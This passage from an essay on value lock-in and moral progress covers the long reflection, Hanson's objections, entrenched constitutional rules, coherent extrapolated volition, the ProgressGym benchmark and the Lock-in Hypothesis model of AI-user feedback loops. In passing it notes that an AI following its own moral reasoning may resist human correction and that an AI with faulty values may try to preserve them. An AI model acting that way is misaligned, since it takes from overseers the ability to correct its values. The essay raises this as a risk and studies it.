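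A society that stays open can choose again later. Suppose it faces the first set of figures once a century, with the same q, d and c each time. The chance that its values are wrong falls from 30 to 22 per cent after one century, and to about 19 per cent after two. A third century would reduce it by only 1.3 percentage points, less than the 2 points lost by staying open. On these figures, the best choice is therefore two centuries of openness followed by lock-in. If the society stayed open for ever, the chance would settle at d/(q + d), or about 17 per cent, because people would then spoil sound values as often as they corrected mistaken ones.

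But people have to estimate p, q and d from inside their present moral framework, so the calculation is least reliable for the societies that have the most to correct. A Virginia planter in 1850 might have put the chance that his society's values were mistaken at 5 per cent. With the other figures unchanged, he would have compared 0.025L with 0.115L and chosen to make slavery permanent. He would also have mixed up q and d, because he would have counted abolition as spoiling sound values.

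People can reduce this problem by estimating p from the record of past societies instead of their own confidence. Williams's argument that nearly all of them had serious moral blind spots suggests that p is high. So does MacAskill's argument, as reported in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (2026), that the best possible future is a narrow target, which humanity would have to aim at deliberately and may well miss. He also told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he has "no clue" what a good society with advanced AI would look like.

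The other two figures are harder to find. We can't estimate q from collections of famous recantations because they leave out mistakes nobody noticed. Historians who count how often societies corrupted sound values must first decide which values were sound.

### The long reflection

MacAskill's ideal is a "long reflection", in which people make themselves safe from catastrophe and then debate what is good before they do anything irreversible, such as locking in values or spreading to other stars. Its supporters disagree about how long it should last. Toby Ord suggests centuries or more, Hilary Greaves and her co-authors perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill has mentioned a million.

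Hanson opposes the long reflection in his reply, *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), and gives two reasons in his later review of MacAskill's book. He doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values in the past, so he doesn't expect it to do much in future. He also thinks that a central power strong enough to stop countries from competing, or from taking irreversible steps, might well entrench its own values and so cause the lock-in that the reflection was meant to prevent.

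In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant attributes the dispute to a difference in values, saying that Hanson doesn't want the future to go well by anything like present human standards. This may explain why Hanson minds unregulated competition less than MacAskill does, but it doesn't answer Hanson's point about power, because someone who cares a great deal about present values has even more reason to fear a world government that might replace those values.

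The five mistaken reforms partly support Hanson's doubts about deliberation, since very little of the correction came from thinking alone. A period of reflection made up mainly of philosophers' debates would leave out most of what corrected them. MacAskill also wants free speech and a variety of political experiments. But some experiments harm people who can't object, as Kentler's did, so the reflecting society would still need moral rules about which ones to allow.

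A very long reflection would also give values more time to drift. People whose opinions had changed over 100,000 years without improving would still feel that they had learned something.

MacAskill has since used the term "viatopia", and *Why Viatopia is Important* quotes him defining it as "a state of the world where society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes". Viatopia doesn't require everyone to stop and think for a fixed period. But people would still have to use their present values to judge whether their society was guiding itself well.

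In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill also proposes a more modest measure, which resembles Williams's sunset clauses. Major new laws and institutions would expire unless people renewed them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to lapse after 19 years because he believed that the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began with temporary agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. MacAskill thinks such arrangements suit questions that nobody is yet wise enough to settle, such as what rights AI systems should have and who should own resources in space.

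An expiry date makes people review a decision, but it doesn't ensure that they hear from those the decision harms. Berlin's authorities could have renewed Kentler's placements every year without learning anything from the boys, unless the rule also required somebody independent to speak to them in private before each renewal.

### Locking in the freedom to change

An open society can vote to stop being open, or a tyrant can close it by force. MacAskill therefore accepts a "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Finnveden and colleagues likewise suggest an institution that resists all change except the few kinds its founders endorsed, such as change through democratic votes or moral reflection. They note that building it might require some of the same methods as locking in particular values. In terms of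 the calculation, the aim is to reduce d without reducing q.

The effects of entrenching a rule in a constitution depend heavily on the rule. West Germany's constitution of 1949 forbids amendments that would remove the protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy. In March 1861, the United States Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery in the states, but the Civil War began before enough states had ratified it. The German rule mostly protects people's ability to object and to change other laws, whereas the American amendment would have protected slavery from the people most likely to object to it.

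Even a rule that protects only the means of correction contains a moral view about who may use them. If the Athenians had made their democracy permanent, they would have excluded women and slaves permanently. A rule that lets later generations extend the vote but never withdraw it isn't safe either, as MacAskill's discussion of digital beings suggests. If AI systems had the vote, they could multiply so fast that they would soon hold almost all the voting power. If giving them the vote had been a mistake, people could not then take it back.

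Some entrenched rules are still more dangerous than others. A protected right to own slaves gives nobody a way to discover the mistake, whereas a protected right to criticise the constitution at least lets people say that it leaves somebody out. But Hanson's worry about central power still applies, because somebody has to enforce the protected rules, and the people being restrained need some way to tell whether the enforcers are protecting openness or only themselves.

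### Asking what people would want if they knew more

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". By this he meant roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The AI would act only where these wishes largely agreed.

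A common argument for this approach uses a thought experiment in which the ancient Greeks built such an AI. If they had given it their own values, it might have preserved slavery for ever. Modern people who gave an AI their own values could be making the same kind of mistake without being able to see it. They should therefore look for a method that would have worked even if the Greeks had used it.

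This is a good test of any plan to make values permanent, but it is hard to pass. Greek citizens might have asked the AI to work out only what citizens would want. Yudkowsky includes all of humanity, which would bring in slaves, but that choice already reflects a moral view that many Greeks rejected. Some of his conditions also assume more than others. More knowledge would have helped Las Casas whatever his values were. But a Spartan might have wished to feel less pity, and a cult member might wish to have fewer doubts, so making people more like who they wish to be could strengthen their mistakes.

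It would also be hard to check the result. Suppose the AI reported that people who knew more would want to bring back slavery. Almost everyone would conclude that the AI had made an error. If they are entitled to reject the report for that reason, they are still using present values to judge the method, but if they have to accept whatever the AI reports, they can't protect themselves against a faulty method. It would be safer for the AI to give its reasons and let people decide whether these expose a mistake they can recognise, which is how Taylor and MacIntyre think people come to accept a new outlook. This would be slower, and it might miss truths that people cannot yet appreciate.

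MacAskill makes a similar case for giving AI systems a good way of revising their moral views instead of a fixed list of values. He argues in *How to Make the Future Better* that an AI with a slightly faulty way of reasoning may correct it, while an AI with slightly faulty values will probably try to preserve them. He doesn't expect companies to take this advice, because they will want their systems to make predictable judgements, keep to the status quo and avoid controversy. The approach also conflicts with safety, since an AI that follows its own moral reasoning may be less willing to let people correct it.

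### Training AI on the history of values

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to build a framework in which AI systems can learn from past moral change. They were concerned that AI systems learn today's moral blind spots from human writing and then reinforce them in their users. The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of historical text from 1221 to 2022, including books, newspapers, speeches and legal documents. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they further trained two versions of Llama 3, Meta's language model, on text from that century. This produced 18 models to represent the people of the nine centuries. The researchers then measured each model's values on 19 scales, using 5,104 questions, many of them about moral dilemmas.

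The researchers set AI systems three tasks. In the first, a system sees the preferences of each century's model in turn and has to keep up with them. In the second, it has to predict the values of later centuries. In the third, the system and the model that represents people influence each other, because the researchers also train that model on the system's answers. They then check how close the model has come to the values of later centuries.

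The researchers compared retraining the system on the preferences of each new century with projecting past changes in preferences into the future and training the system on the projection. They combined each approach with two standard methods of training on human preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits this step.

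Neither approach was clearly better. With RLHF, the best projection method scored 29.5 on anticipating later values, against 23.3 for the best method without projection. With DPO, the method without projection was slightly ahead, by 31.7 to 31.3. On the third task, some projection methods left the model unable to follow instructions, so the researchers could not score them. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. They also say that their historical models are limited in how well they reflect changes in values, and that their texts come from too few cultures. More than 99 per cent of the documents are in English. Llama 3 had also been trained on a huge amount of modern text, so its thirteenth-century version may be closer to a modern imitation of a medieval person than to a real one.

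The way the researchers score the last two tasks is a bigger problem for recognising progress. A system scores well by coming close to the values of later centuries, so the test treats whatever came later as better, although the researchers describe their approach as neutral about values because they assume no direction of progress in advance. Judicial torture became more common in parts of Europe when states revived Roman law, and the same test, built at that time, would have rewarded a system for learning to accept torture.

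Projecting a trend can't separate progress from drift either. If values follow a random walk, the best forecast is that they will stay where they are, and any past trend a system finds is due to chance. If the trend is real, as Strimling and his colleagues found for some American opinions, a good forecast shows what people will believe, but not whether they will be right. A system that had learned from West German legal reforms between 1965 and 1975, when sexual prohibitions were disappearing one after another, might well have predicted that the protection of children would go next. A developer who equated the trend with progress would have trained the system to approve of removing that protection.

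A better test would include mistakes as well as successes and require the system to tell them apart using only what people knew at the time. It would need steps shorter than a century, because century-long steps would hide the West German demand and its reversal. Someone would also have to label the cases as good or bad by present standards, which is circular. As with Kitcher's method, starting from a few cases that nearly everyone agrees on would reduce the circularity but not remove it.

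### How people and AI might confirm each other's mistakes

Tianyi Qiu, who led the work on ProgressGym, has since studied how lock-in could happen without anyone planning it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which AI models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users, and then learn from the same users again. The users take the AI's answer for independent confirmation, although it partly repeats what they said earlier. The AI makes the same mistake when it learns from them.

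Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each person makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement in every round. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group converges on the truth if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1

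and on a false belief if the product is greater than 1. With 100 people, it is enough for both weights to be slightly above 0.1.

This is because confidence is multiplied by the product each time it passes from the people to the AI and back. If the product is 1.1, initial confidence grows nearly 14,000-fold in 100 round trips, while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. The people keep collecting good evidence, but it soon has almost no weight compared with their amplified early errors. If the product is 0.9, the effect of those errors fades and the evidence eventually outweighs them.

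The researchers also ran simulations in which a language model played 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority. The authority's opinions came from the people themselves. On four political and social questions, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group always ended up close to one extreme. However, unlike real people, who argue with each other and check facts elsewhere, the simulated people brought no new evidence to the discussion, and the researchers had told them to treat the authority as an expert.

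The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. The moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages became less varied over time in conversations with GPT-4, but more varied, on the same measure, in conversations with the older GPT-3.5. The trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three updates they could study. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, though only two results were statistically significant. The researchers say they aren't yet certain why the drops occur, and recommend randomised experiments.

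Less variety is also an imperfect sign of lock-in. Opinion about slavery is far less varied now than it was in 1800, because people were persuaded that it is wrong. A more direct test would introduce good evidence against the group's shared belief and measure how many people changed their minds. The researchers list this among the things they would most like to simulate next.
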